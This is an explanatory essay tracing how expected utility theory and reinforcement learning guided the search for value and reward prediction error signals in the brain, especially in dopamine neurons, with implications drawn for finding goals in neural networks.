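# How economic and learning theory guided the search for value signals in the brain, and what this implies for finding goals in neural networks

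## What were neuroeconomists looking for?

Neuroeconomics is the study of how brains make decisions about rewards and costs. It combines economists' account of choice with neuroscientists' measurements. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, date the field from a 1999 report of neurons that seemed to signal pure value. Until then, economists had mostly treated the mind and the brain as black boxes, as *The description–experience gap* recounts. Schultz (2008), in *Introduction. Neuroeconomics*, described the new field's hope as "opening the box".

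Expected utility theory and reinforcement learning shaped what neuroeconomists expected to find in the brain. Expected utility theory is economists' standard model of choice under risk. Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect reward. Each defines value mathematically, and precisely enough that someone recording from a monkey's neuron can check whether the neuron's firing tracks that value.

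This history bears on whether anyone can find out what a learning system wants by inspecting it, without first having a formal account of wanting. The question has practical importance for people who study artificial neural networks, because they can read every number inside a trained network and still not know which of those numbers, if any, amount to a goal. Neuroscientists have worked on a version of this problem for about thirty years, and they had a formal account from the start.

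### Utility from choices

Economists infer people's preferences from what they choose, not from what they say or feel, and call these revealed preferences. Suppose a shopper buys four apples when apples cost 2 dollars each and oranges cost 1 dollar. She could have bought four oranges for half the money, so she has revealed that she prefers the apples. The next day the prices swap, and she buys four oranges although four apples would have cost half as much. She has now revealed the opposite preference. A utility function is a rule that gives every bundle of goods a number, with a higher number for more goods. No utility function can fit both of her purchases.

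Longer loops, with A over B, B over C and C over A, cause the same trouble. Economists call the absence of such loops the generalised axiom of revealed preference. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that this one condition is enough: if the record of purchases contains no loop, then some well-behaved utility function exists that the shopper maximised every time, given what she could afford. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, show how to build one. Write $x^t$ for the bundle she bought on occasion $t$ and $p^t$ for the prices she faced. The analyst solves a linear programming problem to get two numbers for each occasion, $u^t$ and a positive $\lambda^t$, and then sets

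$$U(x)=\min_t\,\big[u^t+\lambda^t\,p^t\cdot(x-x^t)\big].$$

The right-hand side uses only data from the shopping record, and none about the shopper's mental states. The construction also assumes that the shopper prefers more to less. If the analyst drops this assumption without replacing it, any record fits a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles, so the hypothesis of utility maximisation rules out no possible record.

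Utilities of this kind represent little more than the order of someone's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent those preferences, and so do 100, 2 and 1. An order alone gives a neuroscientist little to compare with firing rates, which vary in amount. Economists turned to gambles to learn how much better one option is than another.

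### Utility from gambles

In the St. Petersburg game a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2^{n-1}$ dollars if that happens on toss $n$. Each possible length of game adds half a dollar to the average winnings, and since there are infinitely many lengths, the average is infinite. Yet people will not pay even 10 dollars to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that players weigh the subjective value of the money, which grows more slowly than the money itself. The expected utility of a gamble $L$ is then

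$$EU(L)=\sum_k p_k\,u(o_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of outcome $o_k$ and $u(o_k)$ its utility. With a logarithm for $u$, and leaving aside what the player already owns, the infinite sum shrinks to $\log 2$, so the game is worth as much as 2 dollars for certain. The solution is less tidy than it looks. Hayden and Niv point out that a curve bent sharply enough to explain real people's reluctance to play does not fit the choices they make elsewhere.

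Bernoulli's other example works better as a measuring device. A lottery ticket carries an even chance of 20,000 ducats and an even chance of nothing. A rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it and a poor man may not, although the average payout is 10,000 for both. How would one measure the difference between them? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, following an earlier idea of Frank Ramsey's, gave the answer in 1944. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and of 20,000 ducats at 1. Offer the poor man 9,000 ducats for certain or a ticket for the 20,000, and raise the ticket's chance of winning until he no longer minds which he gets. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, then

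$$u(9{,}000)=\tfrac14\cdot 0+\tfrac34\cdot 1=\tfrac34.$$

For him, 9,000 ducats is 45 per cent of the money but 75 per cent of the utility. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, so utilities of 1, 4 and 5 describe him just as well as 0, 3/4 and 1. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful, so those are all that a neural signal could match.

The procedure assumes that he judges tickets by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that he can be described this way exactly when his preferences over gambles obey four axioms. Completeness means that he can compare any two gambles. Transitivity rules out loops, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Continuity means that if he ranks B between A and C, some gamble with A and C as its possible outcomes is exactly as good to him as B. Independence means that mixing the same third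 prize into two gambles, with the same probability, never changes which one he prefers.

People often break the last of these. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, most people would take 2,400 dollars for certain over a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Removing the shared 66 per cent chance of 2,400 from both options leaves a 34 per cent chance of 2,400 against a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, and many of the same people switch to the larger prize. No utility function fits both choices, so before looking for utility in a person's brain, researchers have to check that the person's choices fit one.

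### Value as a forecast

Reinforcement learning starts from the other end. The programmer specifies the reward in advance, as a number that the agent receives at each step, and the agent has to find a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions, that collects as much of it as possible. The value function of a policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from a given state:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_{t+1}+\gamma r_{t+2}+\gamma^2 r_{t+3}+\dots\mid s_t=s\big].$$

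Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward at the next step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent can keep a similar value for each action it can take in a state.

Hayden and Niv distinguish economic value, the worth of one good to the chooser, from the value function $V$, a forecast of all the rewards still to come. Economic value corresponds to the reward $R$. Suppose a light comes on, nothing happens at the next step, and a drop of juice with a reward of 1 arrives at the step after that. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, $V$ is 0.9 when the light comes on, although the light itself brings no reward. A neuron that signals $V$ should therefore respond to the light, but one that signals the worth of juice need not.

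Utility and reward also have to meet different requirements. Rewards in reinforcement learning need a shared scale, because a learner that seeks both food and water has to add them up, but the framework doesn't require the learner's choices to be consistent in the way the economists' axioms do. Economists infer utilities from choices, whereas reinforcement-learning researchers take reward as given and derive behaviour from it. In animals the reward function isn't known, so experimenters usually assume one, most often by counting drops of juice.

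### "As if"

Neither economic theory nor learning theory implies that a value physically exists anywhere in the chooser. Milton Friedman illustrated this for economics in 1953 with an expert billiards player who makes his shots as if he had worked out the geometry. An observer can predict the shots well by assuming that the player calculates the geometry, even though he doesn't. Most economists have been content to use utility in the same way, to predict choices without claiming that the chooser calculates it.

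The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a sharper version of the worry, which is that someone can be representable by a utility function without having one. Anyone whose preferences fit the expected-utility description also fits a rival description, in which her degrees of belief break the laws of probability and she does not maximise expected utility, so her choices cannot settle which description is true of her.

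Reinforcement learning theory doesn't imply that an agent stores values either. We can write down the value function of an agent that acts at random and stores nothing, and some algorithms adjust the policy directly without estimating what each action is worth. Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An agent that learns its policy directly may end with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 on them, and we couldn't tell from those weights that the second action yields twice as much as the first. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that such an agent still relies on a single scale of value while it learns, since total reward determines which weights go up. That seems right, but it means an experimenter would have to look for the value signal during learning rather than at the moment of choice.

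Neuroeconomists had a stronger hypothesis than either theory. As Sripada puts it, utility in economics reflects preferences, while value in neuroeconomics is supposed to generate them. If they were right, the brain places each option on one internal scale, a common currency for comparing food with safety or money with leisure, and the positions on that scale cause the choice.

In *Neural Economics and the Biological Substrates of Valuation*, Montague and Berns (2002) argued that any moving animal needs a common currency for value. The animal must decide whether to chase new prey or keep eating its last kill, and whether to stay at this pond or forage nearby. These options share no natural unit, so it has to convert them into one. A common currency also simplifies comparison, because a hundred goods form 4,950 pairs but need only a hundred values. Hayden and Niv are unpersuaded. Someone choosing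 between two apartments can compare them on price alone, and turn to area or neighbourhood only if price does not decide it, without giving either an overall score. The common currency was therefore a reasonable hypothesis about the brain, but it could have been wrong.

*Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* describes the search in three steps. The first, which many researchers skipped, is to check that the monkeys' choices obey the axioms of utility theory. The second is to infer the monkeys' utilities from those choices, and the third is to look for neurons that code those utilities.

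### Where they looked, and with what

Most of the work concerns three parts of the brain. The midbrain, near the top of the brainstem, contains small clusters of neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine. Many of these neurons send fibres to the striatum, a large structure deep in each hemisphere. The striatum is the input stage of the basal ganglia, a group of nuclei involved in selecting actions and forming habits. The orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes, receives information about taste, smell and sight, and also connects to the striatum. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) found that rats needed activity in both the orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum to make economic choices. Human studies often report on the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the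 inner and lower surface of the frontal lobe, and some papers treat the two cortical areas as one.

In single-neuron recording, an experimenter lowers a very thin electrode into the brain of an awake animal, usually a monkey, until its tip lies close to one cell. The electrode picks up the cell's spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons communicate, and the experimenter counts them as the animal sees cues, chooses and drinks. The timing is accurate to about a millisecond, but for most of this history a laboratory recorded only one cell or a handful at a time, out of many millions, so it mattered a great deal where the experimenter put the electrode.

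Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole human brain without surgery. The scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity with a delay of several seconds, in small cubes of tissue that each hold a very large number of neurons. It cannot measure dopamine release, and its slowness limits which experiments are possible. For example, Montague, Berns and their colleagues delivered juice four seconds late on some trials to see how people's brains respond when it comes at an unexpected moment. They did not deliver it early, because they could not easily separate responses less than four seconds apart.

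With either instrument, the researcher gets a series of measurements, one or more per trial, but no label for what they represent. To call a neuron a value neuron, the researcher needs a second series of numbers and has to show that the first follows it. Suppose the poor man with the lottery ticket has a neuron that fires at 0 spikes per second for nothing and 20 for the promise of 20,000 ducats. For 9,000 ducats, it should fire at 9 spikes per second if its firing is proportional to money, but at 15 if it is proportional to subjective value. The prediction of 15 comes from his choices between gambles and the theory that turns those choices into a curve of subjective value.

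## How was the reward prediction error found in dopamine neurons?

Until the early 1990s, two groups of researchers worked on separate problems. Psychologists, and later computer scientists, wrote down rules for how animals learn to predict reward. Meanwhile, Wolfram Schultz's laboratory at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys, largely to understand what goes wrong in Parkinson's disease. The most important rule was complete by 1988, before the laboratory made its best-known recordings, but theorists only began to apply it to dopamine in about 1992.

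### Learning from surprise

Leon Kamin's experiments with rats, published in 1969, showed that an animal can fail to associate a signal with food even when the two occur close together in time. Psychologists had at first assumed that closeness in time was enough. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes the effect with a light and a sound. A rat sees a light followed by food until it reliably expects the food. The experimenter then turns on a sound together with the light and gives the same food. The sound comes just as close to the food as the light does, yet the rat's behaviour shows that it has not learned to associate the sound with food. Psychologists call this blocking, because what the rat already knows about the light blocks learning about the sound.

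The usual explanation is that the light already predicts the food completely, so the food is no surprise and there is nothing left to learn. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes later experiments that supported this explanation, in which animals learned about the added cue if the amount of food or its sensory properties changed when the cue was introduced.

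In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the explanation into a formula. On each trial, the associative strength $A_i$ of every cue $i$ that is present changes by

$$\Delta A_i=k\,\Big(\lambda-\sum_j A_j\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength that the food can support, the sum runs over all the cues present, and $k$ depends on how noticeable the cue and the food are. The bracket is the prediction error. With $\lambda=1$ and $k=0.5$, a light that comes before food rises in strength from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75 and 0.875, and eventually gets very close to 1. If a sound joins it at that point, the bracket is about 0 and the sound gains nothing. If the experimenter doubles the food at the same time, so that $\lambda=2$, the bracket is about 1 and the sound gains 0.5 on its first trial.

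The formula treats a whole trial as one event, so it cannot represent when during the trial the animal expects food. It also gets second-order conditioning wrong. If a sound repeatedly comes before a light that the animal has already learned to associate with food, the animal starts to respond to the sound too, even though food never follows it. The formula predicts that the sound should gain nothing, since $\lambda$ is 0 when no food comes.

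### From trials to moments

The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto removed both limits between 1981 and 1988 with temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that updates value estimates from the difference between successive predictions. They were inspired by data on animal behaviour, not dopamine.

The learner's task is to forecast future rewards by estimating the value function. It could wait until all the rewards had arrived and then correct itself, but it would have to remember every prediction it had made along the way. Sutton and Barto found a way to avoid the wait. If the estimates are right, the value of the current state equals, on average, the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Any departure from that equality is an error, and the learner can calculate it one step later:

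$$\delta=r+\gamma V(\text{next})-V(\text{current}).$$

The algorithm then adds a fraction $\alpha$ of $\delta$ to $V(\text{current})$. Because $\delta$ includes $V(\text{next})$ as well as $r$, a rise in predicted future reward has the same effect as reward itself. The algorithm can therefore handle second-order conditioning. If a sound comes before a light that already predicts reward, the light raises the prediction, and the animal can learn from that rise that the sound predicts reward too.

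In the earlier example, a light is followed by an empty step and then a drop of juice with a reward of 1, with $\gamma=0.9$. Assume also that $\alpha=0.5$, that all values start at 0, and that the light comes on unpredictably, so the value just before it stays at 0. On the first trial, the only error is $1+0-0=1$, at the juice. Half of this error is added to the value of the empty step, which becomes 0.5. On the second trial, reaching the empty step produces an error of $0+0.9\times0.5-0=0.45$, because that step now predicts more reward than the light did. Half of this error is added to the value of the light, which becomes 0.225. On the third trial, the light produces an error for the first time, of about 0.2.

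| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the empty step | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Many | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

After training, the error occurs at the light and no longer at the juice, where it is $1+0-1=0$. If the experimenter withholds the juice after the light, the error at the time the juice was due is $0+0-1=-1$, even though no stimulus occurs then. If juice arrives without the light, the error is 1 again.

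An experimenter can use these numbers to tell three kinds of neuron apart. A neuron that signalled reward would respond to the juice both before and after training. After training, a neuron that signalled the value function would become active at the light and stay active until the juice came. One that signalled $\delta$ would respond briefly to the light, be quiet during the wait, and not respond to the juice.

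### Recordings made for another reason

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain mostly did not fire when animals moved, even though Parkinson's disease destroys most of these neurons and leaves patients with difficulty starting movements and reacting to events. Other laboratories had found no bursts in walking cats, or in monkeys that tracked a target with one arm. Schultz's group had trained monkeys on a task in which several lights and sounds prepared them for a later movement, and the dopamine neurons did not respond to any of those signals.

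The group was "puzzled by the absence of responses to informative sensory stimuli", so it built a simpler task (Schultz, 1986, *Responses of Midbrain Dopamine Neurons to Behavioral Trigger Stimuli in the Monkey*). The door of a box opened and the monkey reached in for a small piece of apple. Of 128 neurons, 70 fired a short burst when the door opened, and only 11 became more active when the food reached the mouth. Schultz concluded that dopamine neurons are involved in "behavioral reactivity", the readiness to respond quickly to a stimulus. Although nobody interpreted the responses this way in 1986, they are also what one would expect from the last row of the table, because the monkeys already knew the task well and the door opened 15 to 40 seconds after the experimenter had closed it.

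The next experiments tested whether the neurons would also respond when a monkey moved without an outside trigger. Romo and Schultz (1990), in *Dopamine Neurons of the Monkey Midbrain*, let monkeys reach into a covered box whenever they liked. The neurons fired when the monkey's fingers touched food, but not when its arm moved or its fingers touched a bare wire in the box. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996), in *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning*, report that more than 80 per cent of the recorded neurons responded this way. When a door opening regularly signalled the food, 77 per cent of neurons burst when the door opened and did not respond to the touch of food.

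In 1992 Tomas Ljungberg, Paul Apicella and Schultz recorded this change as it happened. When a light came on, the monkey had to move its hand from a key to a lever, and it received juice half a second after pressing the lever. At first the neurons fired in bursts when the juice came. Once the monkey had learned the task, they fired in bursts at the light and no longer responded to the juice. With much further training the response to the light shrank as well, perhaps because the monkeys had begun to anticipate the light. The worked example does not reproduce this decline, since its error at the light settles at 0.81.

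The most informative and most puzzling of these papers was *Responses of Monkey Dopamine Neurons to Reward and Conditioned Stimuli* (Schultz, Apicella and Ljungberg, 1993). It reports recordings from 239 neurons while two monkeys learned three harder tasks in turn. An instruction light showed which of two levers to press, and a trigger light showed when to press it. Again, more neurons responded to the juice during learning (25 per cent) than afterwards (9 per cent).

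Some other results were hard to explain. The trigger light predicted juice in every task, but in trained monkeys only 3 of 35 neurons responded to it when it came exactly one second after the instruction light. When the interval varied unpredictably between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds, 36 of 73 did. When a monkey pressed the wrong lever and got nothing, firing dropped at the moment the juice would have come, even though no stimulus had occurred for more than half a second. This happened in all nine neurons with enough such trials to analyse, and the average drop was 59 per cent. Information about the expected time of the juice was somehow reaching these neurons, yet they showed no sustained activity while the monkey waited.

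Schultz and colleagues proposed in 1993 that dopamine neurons respond to whatever alerts the animal and grabs its attention. They inferred from the lack of sustained activity that the neurons do not encode the expectation of reward. To explain the drops in firing, they suggested two inputs, one that excites the neuron when reward arrives and another that inhibits it at the expected time of reward, whether or not reward comes. Together these inputs amount to $r$ minus a prediction, but the paper did not write this as a formula and cited neither Rescorla and Wagner nor Sutton and Barto. A year later, Schultz and Mirenowicz (1994) named unpredictability as the decisive condition in their title, *Importance of unpredictability for reward responses in primate dopamine neurons*. The laboratory was getting close to the idea of a prediction error from its own data, but it still lacked a rule that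 would predict the size of the response or explain why it moved to the cue.

### Applying the theory

Montague, Dayan, Sejnowski and a colleague presented a first version of their theory in a 1992 conference abstract, but the full paper did not appear until 1996. Montague said in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *From Conditioning Monkeys to Drug Addiction* (2013) that journals had rejected the paper seven times, and that he and his co-authors had "tripped and guessed" a basically correct setting for understanding the recordings.

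In their model, a single unit represents the dopamine neurons. It receives the reward $r$ and the change in predicted reward from one time step to the next, and outputs their sum, which is the temporal-difference error without discounting. A real neuron cannot fire a negative number of spikes, so they interpreted positive errors as firing above the resting rate and negative errors as firing below it. To let the model learn when juice would come, they divided the time after a cue into steps and gave each step an adjustable weight. They borrowed this method from Sutton and Barto and did not claim to know how a brain would do it.

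Montague and colleagues first simulated the 1992 experiment, with a light at step 41 and juice at step 54. Over about 60 trials, the largest error moved from the juice to the light. On every fifteenth trial they withheld the juice to imitate a monkey's mistake, and the output fell below zero at the time the juice usually came. In the middle of training, small errors were spread over the steps between light and juice, much like the 0.45 in the middle column of the table. They pointed out that such small errors might not visibly change a neuron's firing. An experimenter would then see the burst at the juice fade and a burst at the light appear, but no bursts at the times in between.

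Prediction errors could also explain the results with the trigger light. When the trigger follows the instruction light at a fixed interval, the monkey can predict exactly when it will come on, so the trigger adds no information. When the interval varies, the monkey learns from the trigger that juice is now close. In the simulations, a second cue stopped producing an error if it always came ten steps after the first, but it kept producing errors, however long the training lasted, if the delay varied between nine and eleven steps.

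Neurons that signal errors would be quiet during the wait, because a constant expectation produces no error. The expectation is stored in the weights. Montague and colleagues noted that the 1993 paper had treated sustained firing as the sign of an expectation, but that a brain can represent an expectation without it.

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, which brought Schultz together with two of the theorists in 1997, is a review of existing recordings with a model beside them. It gave the hypothesis its standard form, based on three responses:

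- Dopamine neurons burst when reward comes unexpectedly.
- They do not respond to reward that a cue has fully predicted, and burst at the cue instead.
- Their firing falls below its resting rate when a predicted reward fails to come, at the time when it was due.

Schultz and colleagues reported in 1997 that 55 to 80 per cent of dopamine neurons showed these responses, whereas in the 1993 study only 25 per cent responded to juice during learning. The monkeys in the 1993 study had already done tens of thousands of trials on a similar task with the same equipment, so the juice was probably not a complete surprise to them, which may explain part of the gap. Even in the 1997 report, a fifth to nearly half of the neurons did not show these responses.

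The neurons also responded similarly to apple and juice, which fits a signal that combines all kinds of reward into one number. Most did not burst in response to a puff of air to the hand or a drop of salt water. They did burst in response to new stimuli that made the monkey turn towards them, but usually for only a few presentations. A pure reward prediction error would not produce these bursts unless novelty counted as a reward.

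The match was striking, but the theorists had known the data when they built the model, and the way they represented time left them some freedom in fitting them. A better test was to predict something nobody had measured yet. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski had made one such prediction in 1996. If juice suddenly came earlier than usual, the neurons should burst at the new time and dip at the old one.

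### Timing

Schultz's laboratory published the test in 1998. Monkeys chose between two familiar pictures, and the right choice brought juice one second later. When the juice came half a second late, 9 of 14 neurons fired less at the usual time, and 8 fired a burst when it arrived. When the juice came half a second early, 6 of 8 neurons fired a burst when it arrived, but they did not fire less at the usual time.

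The model gets this last case wrong. In the worked example, suppose that juice comes at the empty step in a fully trained animal. The error there is $1+0.9\times1-0.9=1$, which corresponds to the burst. But the value of the empty step is still 1, so when no second drop follows, the error is $-1$, which corresponds to a dip. A real monkey presumably stops expecting the juice once it has had it. Montague and colleagues had warned that the dip depended on how they represented time, while the burst should not. One could fix the model by letting the early juice cancel the prediction, but this requires an assumption about what situation the animal thinks it is in, which is not part of the formula for $\delta$.

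The same 1998 study followed 66 neurons while monkeys learned new pairs of pictures by trial and error. Responses to the juice averaged 193 per cent above background on the first two trials and soon dropped to about 100 per cent as the monkeys' choices improved. Even the early responses were smaller than those to juice that came without warning. This would be expected if the neurons signal an error, because a monkey guessing between two pictures already has an even chance of juice. The size of the burst therefore seemed to depend on how unexpected the juice was, though nobody had yet checked this against a formula.

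### Size

Bayer and Glimcher (2005) made that check in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*. Their monkeys looked from one light to another and got water if they moved their eyes at the right time. They got more water the better they timed it. The best time changed without warning about every hundred trials, so the rewards kept varying.

If the animal corrects its prediction by a fraction $\alpha$ of each error, as learning theory proposes, the prediction becomes a running average of past rewards that gives less weight to older ones. With $\alpha=0.5$, the last reward has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. The prediction error is the current reward minus this average.

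Bayer and Glimcher used linear regression, without assuming this shape, to find which weights on the current reward and the ten before it best predicted a neuron's firing just after the reward was due. The current reward had a large positive weight, and the past ones had negative weights that faded to nothing after six or seven trials, roughly as the theory predicts. If the neurons had simply compared each reward with the previous one, only two weights would have differed from zero. If they had compared it with a plain average, all ten past rewards would have had equal weights.

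Reward history significantly affected the firing of 44 out of 50 neurons, but on average it accounted for only 29 per cent of the variation in a neuron's firing from trial to trial. We can't use this count to estimate how common such neurons are, because Bayer and Glimcher identified dopamine neurons partly by their bursts in response to unexpected reward, and so had already excluded cells that did not burst.

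The neurons signalled errors in this task, but the monkeys don't seem to have used the signal much. Its size on one trial did not predict how they changed their timing on the next, and they changed it most after trials with no reward. Bayer and Glimcher suggest that the signal was suited to learning the value of the eye movement, and that the monkeys used another mechanism to decide when to make it.

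The fit also held only for positive errors. Firing rose in proportion to how far a reward exceeded the running average, but it did not reflect how far a much worse reward fell short, because the neurons had already stopped firing. A typical dopamine neuron in the study fired about five times a second at rest, which is less than one spike per 150-millisecond window, so its firing could increase a lot but barely decrease. Temporal-difference learning needs negative errors as much as positive ones, because without them an animal could never learn to expect less. Bayer and Glimcher therefore suggested that a separate system in the brain might carry the negative errors.

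## Has the prediction-error theory of dopamine held up?

Recordings can show that the firing of dopamine neurons tracks a prediction error, but not that animals learn from the firing. Bayer and Glimcher's monkeys hardly seemed to use the signal. To test whether the firing causes learning, an experimenter has to produce a burst when the theory predicts none and see whether the animal learns. Optogenetics made this possible. Experimenters insert a gene for a light-sensitive channel into chosen neurons, then switch those neurons on or off with light from an implanted optical fibre.

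### Artificial errors

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used the design of Kamin's blocking experiment. Their rats learned over 14 or 15 sessions that a sound meant sugar water. For four more days, a flashing light came on with the sound, and the rats got the same sugar water. Rats normally learn little about the light, because they already expect the sugar. In the main group, a one-second train of laser pulses activated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, one of the midbrain clusters, just as the sugar arrived.

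There were two control groups. One was littermates that received the same laser pulses at the same moments but lacked the gene needed to make their neurons respond. The other had responsive neurons but received the pulses between trials. When the flashing light came on alone a day after the last stimulation, the main group spent more time at the sugar port on the first test trial than either control group, so the rats had kept what they learned. Averaged over all three unrewarded test trials, though, the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

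The stimulation did not seem to work by making the sugar more appealing. When Steinberg and colleagues paired it with one of two flavours of sugar water, the rats did not come to prefer that flavour. In further experiments, they replaced the sugar with water or with nothing. Rats that received stimulation when the sugar was due kept coming to the port for longer, though less eagerly than before.

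Inhibition had the opposite effect. Dudhabhate and Costa cite experiments in which Chang and colleagues reproduced the effects of a negative error by briefly silencing dopamine neurons. Short pauses, but not prolonged ones, could turn a cue into a signal that no reward was coming. *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* reports that learning in mice depended on dopamine activity at the outcome, when the neurons signal an error, and not at the earlier stimulus.

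These experiments show that dopamine can drive learning, but they don't show what the animal learns. A rat that waits at the sugar port when a light comes on could have learned either that the light is good or that sugar follows it, so the unblocking result fits both accounts. In the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, the error changes only the value of whatever came before, and the animal learns nothing about which reward to expect. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments that tested this in rats. Stimulating dopamine neurons led the rats to learn which event followed which, even when neither was a reward, but gave the preceding cues no value of their own.

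### A circuit that computes a difference

The best recent evidence for the temporal-difference account comes from the brain's wiring. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, studied the nucleus accumbens, the lower front part of the striatum, where dopamine release looks most like a reward prediction error. They recorded from dopamine neurons while using light to activate D1 neurons, named for their dopamine receptor, in the nucleus accumbens of mice that had learned no task.

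Steady stimulation made the dopamine neurons burst at its start and dip at its end. In between, they fired slightly below their resting rate, which is a distinctive prediction of the formula. If the D1 neurons signal a constant value $V$ and no reward comes, the error is

$$\delta=0+\gamma V-V=-(1-\gamma)V.$$

The dopamine neurons settled below their resting rate, and stronger stimulation pushed them lower. A circuit that responded only to change would have returned to its resting rate. Campbell and colleagues could therefore use the firing to estimate a discount factor of 0.53 per second, which means that a reward loses about half its value for each second of delay. Masset and colleagues had obtained 0.56 from mice in a behavioural task, but Sousa and colleagues had obtained about 0.9.

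Campbell and colleagues also used a drug to silence the same part of the striatum in mice that had learned that an odour predicted water. The dopamine response to predicted water became much larger, the response to unpredicted water did not, and the response to the odour shrank. This is what should happen if the region supplies the prediction that the dopamine neurons subtract.

In the central experiment, though, the input came from a laser. The experiment shows that the circuit takes a temporal difference of whatever signal the D1 neurons send, but not that this signal normally represents value. Campbell and colleagues also trained mice with an odour followed by artificial dopamine release, and D1 neurons then developed a value-like response to the odour. But the dopamine neurons' response to that odour was only about 5 per cent as large as their response to unexpected water.

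### Signals that do not fit

In 2013 Howe and colleagues found that dopamine in the striatum rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. In the worked example of the light and the juice, the error during the wait falls to zero after training, so there should be no such ramp. Dudhabhate and Costa describe an explanation that Samuel Gershman proposed in 2014, in which the animal's estimate of value curves upwards more steeply as the goal gets closer. If the estimates at three successive steps are 0.5, 0.7 and 1, with $\gamma=0.9$, the errors between them are $0.9\times0.7-0.5=0.13$ and $0.9\times1-0.7=0.2$, so the error grows as the animal approaches the goal. But the algorithm is supposed to correct such errors, so the explanation is incomplete without a reason why the curve stays steep.

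Dopamine neurons also differ from one another more than the early recordings suggested. *Dopamine prediction error signaling in a unique nigrostriatal circuit* (Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández et al., 2025) examined the neurons that project to the rear tip of the striatum in male mice. These neurons signal a prediction error when the mouse learns to fear a cue, but the mouse doesn't need them to associate a cue with reward. This limits the theory's scope but doesn't contradict it for the neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens, where the evidence is strongest.

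Responses to events that leave value unchanged are a more serious problem. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues, 2019) reports that groups of dopamine neurons carry information about what was unexpected, which a single number for better or worse cannot represent. *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition* (Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues, 2022) reports that new but meaningless cues trigger dopamine release in mice, and that the response fades to baseline as the cue repeats. In 1997, Schultz and colleagues had already seen dopamine neurons fire in bursts in response to novelty. Researchers could dismiss these bursts as a side effect at the time, but that is harder now that Dudhabhate and Costa cite evidence that dopamine helps animals learn without any reward.

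### Looking back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed a different algorithm. Instead of asking how often a cue leads to reward, the animal waits for a reward and then checks its memory for what came before. It can convert one answer into the other with Bayes' rule:

$$p(\text{reward}\mid\text{cue})=p(\text{cue}\mid\text{reward})\times\frac{p(\text{reward})}{p(\text{cue})}.$$

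Suppose that a drop of juice follows every cue, but half of all drops come without a cue. Looking back, the animal finds a cue before half of the drops. Drops are twice as common as cues, so the chance of juice after a cue is $0.5\times2=1$. On this account, dopamine signals that an event's cause is worth finding, either because the event is a reward or because it has turned out to cause one.

In simulations, the new algorithm reproduced many of the classic results, including blocking and unblocking. Jeong and colleagues therefore designed eleven tests for which the two theories predict different results, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice. The table shows five of the tests.

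| Test | Temporal-difference prediction | Retrospective prediction | Dopamine result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar water at random times, for mice new to the task | Response to sugar shrinks slightly with experience | Response grows | Grew in every mouse |
| Longer gap before a random drop | Smaller response | Larger response | Larger |
| Reward stops following a learned cue | Cue response disappears along with the licking | Cue response persists | Persisted well after licking stopped |
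| Second cue arrives before the first cue's reward | Dip | Small burst | Small burst |
| Two cues in sequence, with dopamine neurons silenced from the second cue to the reward | No learning, and a dip at the first cue | Slower learning, and a burst at the first cue | Burst at the first cue, and every mouse learned |

The first result is the hardest to reconcile with the theory. A reward prediction error is largest when the animal predicts no reward, so the first drops should have produced the largest responses. The mice licked eagerly from the first delivery, which suggests that the result wasn't due to their needing time to discover that sugar is good.

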